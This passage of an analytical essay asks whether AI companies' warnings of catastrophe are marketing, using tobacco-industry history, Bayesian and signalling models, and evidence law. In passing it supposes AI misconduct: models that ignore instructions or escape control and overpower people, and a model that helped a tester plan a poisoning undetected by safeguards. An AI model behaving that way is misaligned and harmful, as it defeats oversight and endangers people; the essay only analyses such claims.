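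The foundation commissioned two telephone surveys. Interviewers reached 3,439 people aged 12 to 17 just before "truth" began and another 6,233 in the autumn of 2000, with response rates of about 52 percent both times. In the later survey, 75 percent of respondents recalled a specific "truth" advertisement and 66 percent recalled one from Philip Morris. *Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) used the surveys to compare teenagers who had seen each campaign with those who had not. Seeing "truth" was consistently associated with stronger attitudes against tobacco, while seeing the Philip Morris advertisements generally was not. Teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements were also more open to smoking.

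The company's advertisements may have made teenagers want to smoke, or teenagers who were already curious about smoking may have noticed and remembered the advertisements more. A survey that asks about the advertisements and the desire to smoke at the same time can't separate the two explanations. Several of the researchers also worked for the foundation behind the competing campaign.

Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising*, used television ratings instead of relying on memory to estimate how often an average teenager in each of 75 media markets would have seen the companies' advertisements. They matched these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students between 1999 and 2002, and adjusted for tobacco policies, other antismoking advertising and differences between students and places. The advertisements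 aimed at young people had little relation to the students' smoking or their beliefs about it.

The companies also made advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking, and the results for these were worse. Among students in grades 10 and 12, each additional viewing over four months was associated with 12 percent higher odds of having smoked in the past month (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 19 percent). If 20 students in 100 would otherwise have smoked, that means about 22. Students who had more exposure to the advertisements also thought smoking was less harmful and approved of it more. These are correlations, and the companies might have bought more airtime where teenage smoking was rising for some reason the researchers had not measured.

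A third study, *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009), followed 16,327 students through three rounds of a school survey between 2000 and 2002. Fewer than half of the students who began the survey completed all three rounds. Among students who at first did not intend to smoke soon, those who later reported frequent recall of the Philip Morris campaign had 76 percent higher odds of developing that intention than those who barely recalled it. But they were no more likely to have started smoking, and the other four measures of intention showed no relation to the campaign. Among students at low risk of smoking, frequent recall was associated with somewhat stronger beliefs against smoking. So there is fairly strong evidence that the youth campaign did little good, but only weak evidence that it caused smoking.

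The campaign may still have done what the company wanted. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* cites internal documents indicating that such campaigns were mainly public relations, and that tobacco companies tracked press coverage and their own image instead of whether fewer teenagers smoked. *Big Surprise*, a factsheet from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which opposes the industry, reports that young people who saw the advertisements felt more favourable towards tobacco companies. Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programmes, admitted at a trial that they aimed to delay smoking until the age of 18, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*. A company spokesman refused to comment on whether the 2006 study was valid.

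A slogan like "Think. Don't Smoke" is hard to call false because it contains no claim about cigarettes. It is advice to teenagers not to smoke, without the reason that might have convinced them.

### Liggett's admissions

In March 1997 Liggett, which had lost in court to Rose Cipollone's husband, became the first big American cigarette maker to admit that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema. As part of a settlement with 22 states, it also admitted that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had aimed its marketing at minors. Liggett agreed to print on its packs that smoking is addictive, to pay the states a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years, and to hand over internal papers, including records of meetings with other companies' lawyers. Its rivals went to court to block the release of those papers.

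Liggett made the admission as part of settling with states that had sued it. With only about 2 percent of the market, it could not afford to keep fighting them all. So the admission was not simply a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the person who makes it and often seems more credible for that reason. It later brought Liggett other benefits. Under the industry-wide settlement of 1998, Liggett owed the states money only on sales above roughly 1.65 percent of the market, so it could sell cigarettes for less than its larger competitors. When Judge Kessler ruled against the industry in 2006, she ordered no remedies against Liggett.

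Liggett's statement was a legal manoeuvre, but it was also true, as medical researchers had shown decades before. The papers were better evidence than the admission because people could read them without having to trust Liggett.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 law

Philip Morris, the largest company, moved more slowly. In October 1999 it acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases, but it did not say whether it agreed. Within a few years it was asking Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Congress did so in June 2009, with a law that allowed the agency to restrict marketing, control ingredients and review new products before sale. The law also required large new warnings on packs, with pictures and statements such as "Smoking can kill you."

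R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, which its opponents nicknamed the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Marlboro, Philip Morris's main brand, had around 40 percent of the American market. Opponents argued that smokers would stay with the brand they already knew if companies could barely advertise, and that challengers would struggle to launch new products if they needed the agency's permission. Cullman had reportedly seen the same advantage in giving up television advertising forty years earlier.

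The complaint is plausible, though the companies making it had their own commercial reasons. Philip Morris did take on burdens, including fees to fund its own regulation and oversight by an agency that could cut nicotine levels. Several large health organisations, which did not sell cigarettes, also supported the bill. If the law protected Marlboro, that would be a reason to examine the rules on new products closely, but not to think "Smoking can kill you" was an exaggeration.

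The industry was less willing to accept picture warnings, the part of the law that would have changed the pack most. Tobacco companies sued when the agency tried to introduce them in 2012 and again in 2020, and the dispute was still in court when *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* was written. By then, more than 120 countries had required such pictures.

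Companies had also tried to influence the science behind regulation. When the Food and Drug Administration commissioned the Institute of Medicine to report on tobacco products that might do less harm, Philip Morris argued to the institute's committee that it should have a part in the work, citing Canadian expert committees that included industry scientists. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* reports that lawyers and consultants helped the companies prepare what they told the committee, and that the companies were satisfied with the result.

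### A warning that sells the alternative

A tobacco company's main business reason to criticize cigarettes is now that it can sell products that might do less harm. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, makes IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. The company says that cigarettes cause serious disease, that the best choice is to quit, and that smokers who won't quit should switch to something better. It still sells hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year.

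This company's warning about cigarettes is true, but it is also an argument for buying another of the company's products. The company risks losing smokers who quit altogether, but it keeps those who switch. Its comparison of the two products still needs checking, and the Food and Drug Administration accepted only part of it in July 2020. The agency let the company tell American consumers that switching completely reduces their exposure to harmful chemicals, but refused to let it claim that switching reduces the risk of disease, because the evidence did not yet support that claim.

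### What the courts made them say

Kessler's 2006 ruling forced the tobacco companies to publish warnings they did not want. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* describes the order, which required corrective statements on five subjects about which the companies had misled the public, including addiction and secondhand smoke. The companies had to pay for the statements in newspapers, on television, in shops, on packs and on their own websites.

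They fought over the order for more than a decade. In 2015 the appeal judges removed an introduction stating that the companies had deliberately deceived the American public. The first advertisements appeared in November 2017, and viewers heard that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans every day. The "truth" campaign had used the same figure against the industry in 2000, when Philip Morris's own campaign contained nothing like it.

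These statements were clearly not marketing, but they were no truer than Liggett's admission or Philip Morris International's advice to quit. Whether a company gained from a warning about cigarettes was not a reliable guide to whether the warning was true. The company's interest showed more in the wording. The first label read "may be hazardous" where the trade commission had written "death from cancer", and advice to teenagers never mentioned disease. A smoker would have been right to distrust the label's text because the industry had helped to shape it, but wrong to conclude that cigarettes were safer than the label implied, because they were more dangerous.

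## What a motive can and cannot show about a warning

Someone who accepts or rejects a claim solely because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. The German chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but chemists confirmed this one by studying benzene. A company's wish to impress investors may be an equally unreliable source of predictions about human extinction, but a critic who traces the predictions to that wish still has to examine whether they are sound.

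In the 1940s C. S. Lewis described a related habit, which he called Bulverism after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented. A Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how the opponent came to his belief. A columnist does this when he explains why a chief executive would want people to fear his product but never asks whether they should. Richard Seymour avoids this mistake in his Jacobin essay because he argues against the extinction story on grounds separate from motive.

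People who defend the warnings can make a similar mistake. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so showing that a critic committed the genetic fallacy doesn't prove that AI is dangerous.

### When a speaker's bias is relevant

The philosopher Douglas Walton thought that a personal attack was often a corrupted version of a good argument. According to Scientific American, he considered such attacks usually fallacious but legitimate when the criticism bears on the point under discussion. Wikipedia's *Ad hominem* gives the example of a speaker who relies on his own authority. People he asks to take his word for something need to know what he gains if they do.

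If a surveyor tells a house buyer that the roof is sound, for example, it matters that he is the seller's brother. It matters much less if the buyer can inspect the roof herself. Similarly, an AI company that says its researchers have seen alarming things in the laboratory is asking for trust, so it is fair to consider that the company is also selling shares. The share sale matters much less if the company publishes a test that outsiders can run.

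Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss a more aggressive attack, in which one person claims that another's situation makes it inappropriate for him to take a certain view or offer certain criticisms at all. This can amount to poisoning the well, which means discrediting a speaker in advance so that nothing he says afterwards counts. The marketing argument sometimes turns into this, when critics treat a company's warning of danger as advertising and would treat a denial as hiding something. When Jacob Coxon wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt, a determined critic could reply that a marketer would write the same. It is fair to ask such a critic what the company could say or do to convince him it was sincere. If he can't think of anything, his opinion of the company doesn't depend on what the company does.

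### Losing a reason to believe

John Pollock, an American philosopher who studied how people reason from incomplete evidence, distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. A woman sees a vase that looks red and concludes that it is red. If a friend then carries the vase to the window and tells her it is white, she has a reason to think her belief is false, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If she learns only that a red lamp is shining on the vase, she has what he called an undercutting defeater. The vase would look red under that lamp whether it was red or white, so its appearance no longer supports her belief. But she still has no reason to think the vase is white.

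If a company's commercial motive would lead it to issue the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning is not evidence of danger. A listener should return to whatever she thought before she heard it, and keep any other evidence she has. But the motive doesn't show that the warning is false. A critic would need evidence about the product itself to show that. Similarly, learning that a red lamp is shining on a vase removes a reason to think the vase is red, but doesn't show that it is white.

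### The warning and the odds

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 10 percent becomes odds of 1 to 9. To take account of a warning, a listener multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the warning is if the danger is real, divided by how probable it is if the danger is not real:

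new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose she starts at 10 percent. The figure is arbitrary, although it happens to match the estimate that Coxon and Dario Amodei gave for human extinction. Her new probability depends on how companies behave:

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
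| 60% | 60% | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 1 to 27 | about 3.6% |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a warning from a company that warns 6 percent of the time when the danger is real and 2 percent of the time when it isn't would also raise her probability to 25 percent.

A profit motive usually makes a company more likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, which makes the warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose half of all companies would warn for the publicity whatever they knew, while the other half warn 60 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. Then 80 percent of companies with a dangerous product would warn, and so would 60 percent of companies with a safe one. The ratio of these rates is 4/3, down from 3 without the publicity motive, so a listener who initially thought danger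 10 percent likely would raise her estimate to about 13 percent instead of 25. If nine in ten companies would warn for the publicity, she would raise it to only 10.4 percent.

So the more cynical she is about companies, the closer her estimate stays to 10 percent. This kind of cynicism never takes it below 10 percent, because for that she would have to believe that companies warn more often when the danger isn't real than when it is.

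### The sceptic's best case

If a company would warn about its product whether or not the product was dangerous, the warning is not evidence either way. For the warning to be evidence that the product is safe, companies would have to be more likely to warn about safe products than dangerous ones. The sceptic's best argument is that makers of dangerous products keep quiet, as tobacco companies did for decades, so a company that boasts about the danger of its product probably has a harmless one.

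A listener can sensibly move her opinion in the opposite direction from a message if she has certain beliefs about the sender. Researchers have observed voters who already like a candidate and come to like him more after hearing something bad about him. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes conditions in which a rational voter would react this way, though psychologists may attribute the reaction to wishful thinking.

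The tobacco companies' history suggests that makers of dangerous products seldom warn, but the ratio also depends on how often makers of harmless products warn, and they seldom do either. Suppose that only one in 100 makers of dangerous products issues a warning, and that a listener initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a product is dangerous. If one in 1,000 makers of harmless products issues a warning, the ratio is 10, and a warning raises the listener's probability to about 53 percent. If three in 100 do, a warning lowers that probability to 3.6 percent, even though makers of dangerous products are equally secretive in both cases.

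The sceptic also has trouble explaining why AI companies would hide danger as tobacco companies did. The marketing argument assumes that talk of danger attracts customers and investors to AI, which talk of cancer never did for cigarettes. If that is true, a company whose AI really is dangerous can profit from such talk too. It would have no commercial reason to hide the danger, so a warning would be about as likely whether or not the AI was dangerous, and the ratio goes back to about 1.

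A careful sceptic can repair this argument by pointing to a risk that only companies with dangerous products face. If a warning alarms the government into sending inspectors, a company with a harmless product will pass, and it can enjoy the publicity in the meantime. A company with a dangerous product might lose its business, so it has more reason to keep quiet. This version is coherent. If it is right, companies that talk about catastrophe should be relaxed about inspections and rules, since they privately know that the inspectors will find nothing.

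A sceptic who treats a company's warning as evidence must also treat its silence as evidence for the opposite conclusion. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that a viewer who expects car advertisements to improve her opinion of the cars is biased, because nobody should expect a piece of information to move their estimate in a particular direction on average. She may reasonably think better of a car because the company chose to advertise it, but only if she thinks worse of a car when the company chooses not to.

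Suppose companies warn 20 percent of the time when the danger is real and 60 percent of the time when it isn't. If a listener starts out thinking the danger is 10 percent likely, a warning should lower her estimate to 3.6 percent, and silence should raise it to about 18 percent, because the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, must average 10 percent. So a sceptic who finds warnings reassuring should worry more about companies that play the danger down, and it is inconsistent to find both the warnings and the denials reassuring. When Yann LeCun, then at Meta, compared fear of AI to an apocalyptic religion, this sceptic should have become more nervous about Meta.

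A few kinds of evidence would support the sceptic. Someone could count how often companies in many industries were right when they volunteered that their products were dangerous. The sceptic would need a large share of false alarms, and an estimate of how many companies with safe products and how many with dangerous ones said nothing. Internal documents would help even more, as they did with tobacco. They might show an AI company's engineers calling the product weak while its executives told reporters that it could kill everyone. It would also help the sceptic's case if companies with the weakest models gave the loudest warnings and became quieter as their models improved.

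### Talk that costs nothing

A warning is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want similar enough things.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its product is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public considers every level equally likely. The public wants the true figure. The company wants the public to believe a figure 10 points too high, perhaps because a little fear makes the product look powerful. If the public believed exact figures, the company would add 10 to each one. The public would learn to subtract 10, the company would start adding 20, and soon everyone would ignore the figures.

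The public can still believe the company if its messages are vaguer. The company can say "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30. The public will then guess the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". At a true level of exactly 30, the company would like people to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two words. Above 30 it prefers to say "high" and below 30 it prefers to say "low", so it has no reason to lie.

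However, "low" narrows the danger to below 30, while "high" narrows it only to between 30 and 100. So when a company is inclined to exaggerate, people learn more from its reassurances than from its warnings. If it wants the public's estimate of the danger to be 25 or more points too high, the public does best to ignore everything it says.

How much an AI company's warnings can tell the public depends on how much the company wants to exaggerate. A company that wanted people to be as frightened as possible, regardless of the facts, could not inform them through cheap talk. But few companies would want the public frightened enough to demand a ban. A company that wants to exaggerate only moderately can still convey some information, though it will be vaguer than the percentages executives like to give.

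### Advice against a known bias

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, studied how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice and found that a biased adviser can sometimes be more useful than a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's idea to foreign policy, arguing that when an adviser known to favour a policy unexpectedly recommends against it, the advice alerts a leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

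*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) developed Calvert's idea into a model simple enough to work through by hand. A minister is considering a project whose net benefit, for someone with no stake in it, could be anything from −10 to 10, with every value equally likely. The adviser knows the net benefit, adds his own bias to it, and recommends the project if the total is positive. The minister knows the adviser's bias but not the net benefit.

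A neutral adviser approves the project whenever its benefit is above 0, so his approval suggests an average benefit of 5. An adviser with a bias of 6 against the project approves only when the benefit is above 6, so his approval suggests an average of 8. An adviser with a bias of 6 in favour approves whenever the benefit is above −6, so his approval suggests an average of only 2. But if he advises against the project, the benefit must be below −6, and it averages −8. An adviser whose bias is greater than 10 in either direction always gives the same advice, so it provides no information about the benefit.

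This explains Calvert's finding that a rational person should sometimes seek out advice that leans towards what she already thinks. A minister who favours a project learns little when an opponent tells her to drop it, because she expected that, but she may change her mind if a known enthusiast says the same.

Voters seem to discount newspaper endorsements that are predictable. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used surveys from the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, in which 32,014 people named the newspaper they read most and the candidate they supported. They compared readers who answered after their newspaper endorsed a candidate with similar readers who answered before. An endorsement of the Democrat moved readers less when it came from a left-leaning newspaper than when it came from a neutral or right-leaning one, and the reverse held for Republicans.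 Extremely biased newspapers had little or no influence. The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008) reports that unsurprising endorsements changed the preferences of less than 1 percent of voters, while surprising ones changed up to 3 percent. The surveys can't show whether the surprising endorsements went to better candidates.

How much trust a company's warning deserves depends on which way the company leans, and people disagree about AI companies. If an AI company leans towards calling its product safe, as most manufacturers do, a warning goes against its bias and deserves a lot of trust. If it leans towards frightening people, as those who call the warnings marketing believe, then warnings are expected, and those people should take its reassurances unusually seriously. A company can also have both biases, perhaps alarming investors about what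 AI will do in ten years while reassuring customers about what it does today. In that case, a warning about future dangers deserves less trust than one about the current product, even if the same executive gives both.

Companies may also choose messengers whom people are likely to believe. In a second version of their model, Letterie and Swank require the minister to win over a sceptical parliament. She then has a reason to pick an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's, because his approval will persuade its members. A company that wants people to believe its warnings has a similar reason to issue them through a scientist with a reputation for independence. Listeners should therefore ask who picked the speaker as well as what he gains.

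### Paying to be believed

When people have little reason to believe what a company says, it can sometimes convince them by doing something expensive. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the belief or quality it conveys. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with a model of hiring. Suppose a degree earns a worker an extra $60,000, and costs a capable student $40,000 in money and effort but a struggling student $80,000. Only capable students will find the degree worth getting, so an employer can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful.

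A warning is credible only if it costs more than a company with a safe product would gain by imitating it. Suppose such a company would attract an extra $300 million of investment by making its product seem fearsome. If an alarming interview would lose it $20 million in sales, it would still gain by giving the interview, so the interview doesn't make the warning credible. If a six-month delay would cost it $500 million, it would lose $200 million by pretending. A company that delays anyway probably has some reason other than attracting investment.

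The delay also has to be worthwhile for a company with a dangerous product. That company gets the same $300 million and pays the same $500 million. But suppose that during those six months it can fix a fault that would otherwise probably cost it $400 million in lawsuits. It comes out $200 million ahead, so it delays, and outsiders can infer that it had found something wrong. If the expected lawsuits came to only $100 million, neither company would delay, and not delaying would not mean that the product was safe.

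Outsiders rarely know how much a company gained or lost by issuing a warning. A company that announces a delay for safety may not have finished the product, in which case it lost nothing by delaying. It may also have gained more than outsiders realise, for example if the announcement persuaded a government to buy from it. A critic who dismisses a seemingly costly warning as marketing should therefore estimate what the company gained, and a defender should estimate what it gave up.

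A genuine sacrifice answers the charge that a company is insincere, but it shows only what the company believes. People have spent fortunes on mistaken beliefs. Philip Ball suspects that the AI industry has fallen for the myth of its own genius, and that suspicion would apply even to a company that cancelled its best product. To conclude that the danger is real, a listener also needs some reason to think the company knows what it is talking about, such as test results or a record of accurate predictions.

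### Statements against interest in court

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which covers most attempts to prove a fact by repeating what somebody said outside the courtroom, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who said it. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for a statement against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The reasoning resembles Spence's, since both infer what someone believes from what he was willing to give up.

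Speakers often mix damaging admissions with claims that help them. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car rented by Reginald Harris. Harris told a federal agent that a Cuban had given him the drugs, that they belonged to Fredel Williamson, and that he was supposed to leave them in a dumpster. When the agent began arranging a delivery to catch the buyer, Harris admitted that he had made up the Cuban and the dumpster. He said he was taking the cocaine to Atlanta for Williamson, who had been driving ahead of him in another car. Harris later refused to testify, so the trial judge let the agent repeat Harris's statements, and Williamson went to prison.

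Writing for the Court, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor rejected the idea that a whole confession can be trusted because parts of it hurt the speaker. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," she wrote. Six of the nine justices agreed that the exception covers only the individual remarks that hurt the speaker. O'Connor thought a court could admit Harris's statement that he knew there was cocaine in the suitcase, because it gave up his only real defence. But he risked little by naming Williamson and may have helped himself, because minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help convict the leaders.

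When an AI company says "this is dangerous, and we are the careful ones," the first claim is not evidence for the second. Any company would like customers and regulators to think it careful, so people should judge its claim to be careful as they would an advertisement. The same goes for the claim that reckless rivals will build the technology if careful companies don't. It may be true, but a company that makes it is shifting the blame to someone else, as Harris did when he named Williamson.

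Even "this is dangerous" may not be against the company's interest. O'Connor pointed out that a court can judge this only in context, and that a harmless-sounding remark such as "Sam and I went to Joe's house" may be damaging if it links the speaker to a conspiracy. Conversely, an alarming remark may do the speaker little harm. A company that says AI might someday threaten humanity admits nothing about its own conduct and implicates its competitors as much as itself. It would risk far more by announcing that the model it sells today had helped a tester plan a poisoning and that its safeguards had failed to detect it, because victims could use that in a lawsuit and customers might leave. That announcement deserves more credit as a statement against interest, even though it sounds less dramatic.

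The justices disagreed about how far to separate the parts. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three others, would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so he lost little by admitting his involvement, and doing so made his accusation of Williamson more convincing. Anthropic's World Cup commercial fits her description fairly well, since it seems to have shown the danger to make the company's caution attractive. Anthony Kennedy, joined by two others, would have allowed more of the related remarks that neither helped nor hurt the speaker. But he too would have excluded self-serving remarks, and he would have excluded a whole confession if the speaker probably made it to win leniency. By his standard, people should be especially wary of a company that describes dangers to lawmakers while negotiating for rules that suit it.

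Since December 2024, judges in criminal cases have also had to consider outside evidence for and against a confession, where some had considered only how and why the speaker made it. According to the committee note to the amended rule in the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, this includes evidence such as proof that a man who confessed to a crime was nearby when it happened. People who hear a company's warning can also consider outside evidence, and unlike the judge in Williamson's trial, they can often question the speaker and ask for his test results.

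The Supreme Court set aside the judgment against Williamson and sent the case back to the lower court to re-examine each of Harris's statements. It did not find Williamson innocent. Other evidence still implicated him. His sister's initials were on the luggage, his name was on the rental agreement, and the police had found an envelope addressed to him in the glove compartment.

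## How talk of danger can benefit a seller

A critic who discounts a warning because the seller gains from it should be able to explain how the seller gains. Each benefit that critics of AI companies propose depends on certain conditions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Danger as proof of power

When a company says its AI could break into a bank's computers, a listener may infer that the AI is very good with software. A bank that wants to find its own weak points might pay for that skill, and an investor might expect many banks to do so. The warning can help the seller in this way even if nobody finds danger exciting.

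Talk of danger can help to sell a product only if the harm and the value come from the same property. Chilli sauce hurts because of the capsaicin its buyers pay for, so a skull on the bottle can help to sell it. Smokers want nicotine, but most of the cancer comes from other substances in the smoke. A reactor's risk of meltdown doesn't make its electricity more useful. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, regards the AI companies' talk of extinction as a trick that the nuclear companies never tried. But nuclear companies could not have won customers by talking about meltdowns, whatever they believed about the risk.

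For a warning to attract a buyer, he must also expect the harm to fall on somebody else or not to happen. A bank wants software that breaks in when told to and stops when told to. So a warning that criminals could misuse a model advertises its skill, while a warning that the model sometimes ignores instructions describes a fault. Stories about extinction usually involve an AI that can overpower people and that nobody can control. Its ability might impress a customer, but the lack of control is a reason not to give it his passwords. An investor may be less put off, since he can hope the company will solve the control problem before he sells his shares.

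Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion while people were talking about extinction, according to figures that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They see no evidence that the talk caused the investment. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made more people worry, which is plausible, although they don't test it. A researcher could test whether warnings attract investment by giving investors descriptions of a company that differ only in whether its founder warns of catastrophe, and asking how much they would put in.

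Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises three experiments on warning labels for violent television programmes, published in 1996 by the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack. They tested whether a label makes a programme less attractive, because it suggests harm, or more attractive, because people dislike being told what to do. Labels increased interest, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. The effect was strong in people who agreed with statements such as "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite." In the third experiment, a label that advised viewers to use discretion attracted more interest than one that only said the film contained violence.

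Both labels in that third experiment told viewers that the film was violent. If the violence alone had attracted people, the plain label should have worked as well. The advice seems to have attracted them, and an AI company that calls its technology dangerous rarely advises customers to stay away. Not everyone reacts this way, either. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt, 2012) cites an overview according to which age ratings and content warnings attract children between 8 and 17 but may put off younger ones.

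People also don't always act on the attraction. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) told 360 students they were taking part in a taste test of cream cheese. One group saw labels giving the share of calories from fat, another saw the same labels with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and a third saw no labels. The students who read the warning wanted to taste the full-fat cheese a little more than those who read only the fat content, but the difference was small (0.18 standard deviations) and not quite statistically significant. The students who read the warning did not want it more than those who saw no label.

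When the students chose a cheese to eat, those who had read the warning picked lower-fat ones than those who saw no label, by 0.24 standard deviations. So the warning had roughly its intended effect, although Bushman closes by saying that warning people about unhealthy products may only make them want the products more. He suggests that people heed warnings about fat because they can't claim that it clogs only other people's arteries, whereas they often say that television violence affects only others. Someone who buys an AI model can likewise believe that fraud or hacking will harm only other people, but can't believe that about human extinction.

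### Trust through candour

Warnings can raise sales even when nobody admires the danger. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed people an advertisement for cigarettes or artificial sweeteners, with or without a warning about side effects, and then let them buy the product. People who could have the product straight away bought less if they had seen the warning. But when delivery was three months off, or two weeks had passed since the advertisement, those who had seen the warning bought more than those who had not.

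The researchers found this pattern in four studies. They think a warning makes the seller seem honest, and that with time or distance people give more weight to the honesty and less to the side effects. *Scary Health Warnings Can Boost Sales* (Carmon, Steinhart and Trope, 2013) describes one of the experiments, which used 71 smokers. That is a small number to divide between different advertisements, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can occur than of its size. In *Warnings about risky side effects can boost sales*, Carmon thinks that telling people about the risks of an investment could also make them more likely to invest, depending on the timing. If he is right, a company that warns about AI months before it sells shares might benefit more than one that warns on the day of the sale.

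Candour helps most when the speaker seems to be acting against his own interest. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument about how much power prosecutors should have, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for prosecutors to have less power, which would have suited him, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for them to have more.

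Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken got a similar result in 1978 with a speech in which a political candidate accused a company of polluting a river. Students found the speech more persuasive if they read that the candidate had a business background, or that he was addressing the company's supporters, than if they thought he was an environmentalist speaking to other environmentalists.

In both experiments, the speaker gained trust because the audience thought his words might harm his own interests. An AI company can gain trust this way only from listeners who think its warnings hurt it. People who believe the warnings are marketing will give them as little trust as readers gave the criminal when he asked for weaker prosecutors. So as critics convince more people, a company can gain less trust by talking about danger.

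Sellers who admit a drawback usually go on to answer it. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments comparing one-sided messages with messages that also mentioned the other side. Messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised an objection without refuting it were generally less persuasive. In advertising, though, an unrefuted objection made the advertiser more credible and didn't noticeably affect how well the product sold. Anthropic's World Cup commercial used the more effective form, showing the danger and then offering hope.

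A company that is candid about one product may also win trust for another. In experiments with food brands, *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* found that people trusted a product more after the brand had volunteered a drawback of a different product than after it had praised that other product. They also seemed more willing to buy, but this result lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Similarly, an AI company's frankness about the systems it expects to build later could make today's chatbot seem more trustworthy.

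The same experiments found that trust rose less when the drawback was unexpected. Surprise seemed to have the opposite effect with the criminal, but his readers were surprised by which side he took, whereas the shoppers were surprised by something bad about the food. A person who learns that a company's technology might kill her could be impressed by the company's honesty and still avoid the technology.

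### Rules that burden rivals

The economist Bruce Yandle, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how some regulations attract two different groups of supporters. His example was laws in parts of the United States that banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws left them without legal competitors that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly give them money. The two groups didn't need to cooperate.

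A bootlegger wants a law that closes liquor stores without adding police to catch bootleggers. Anyone who suspects an AI company of wanting regulation for its own benefit should likewise look at which activities the company's preferred rule would restrict and which it would leave alone.

In Yandle's story, the bootleggers stay out of sight because their open support for sobriety would embarrass the Baptists. An AI company that campaigns openly for safety rules makes its own interest easy to spot. It would do better to let university researchers with nothing to sell make the case. Bristow and colleagues worry that this already happens, and that well-meaning academics and charities unintentionally help the companies when they talk about existential risk. If so, the companies' own warnings may benefit them less than those of the academics and charities.

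A company can profit from a rule it has to obey if the rule also raises its competitors' costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained this in their 1983 paper "Raising Rivals' Costs". A company that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money at once and may never get it back. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, it may gain immediately, even if its own costs go up too.

Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $20 million a year, whatever its size. A company with 100 million customers pays 20 cents per customer. A small competitor with 2 million customers makes $6 a year on each, but the law would cost it $10 per customer, so it closes. If half its customers move to the large company, which makes $25 a year on each, the large company earns another $25 million and is $5 million better off after paying for its own compliance. If fewer than 800,000 move, it loses money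 on the law.

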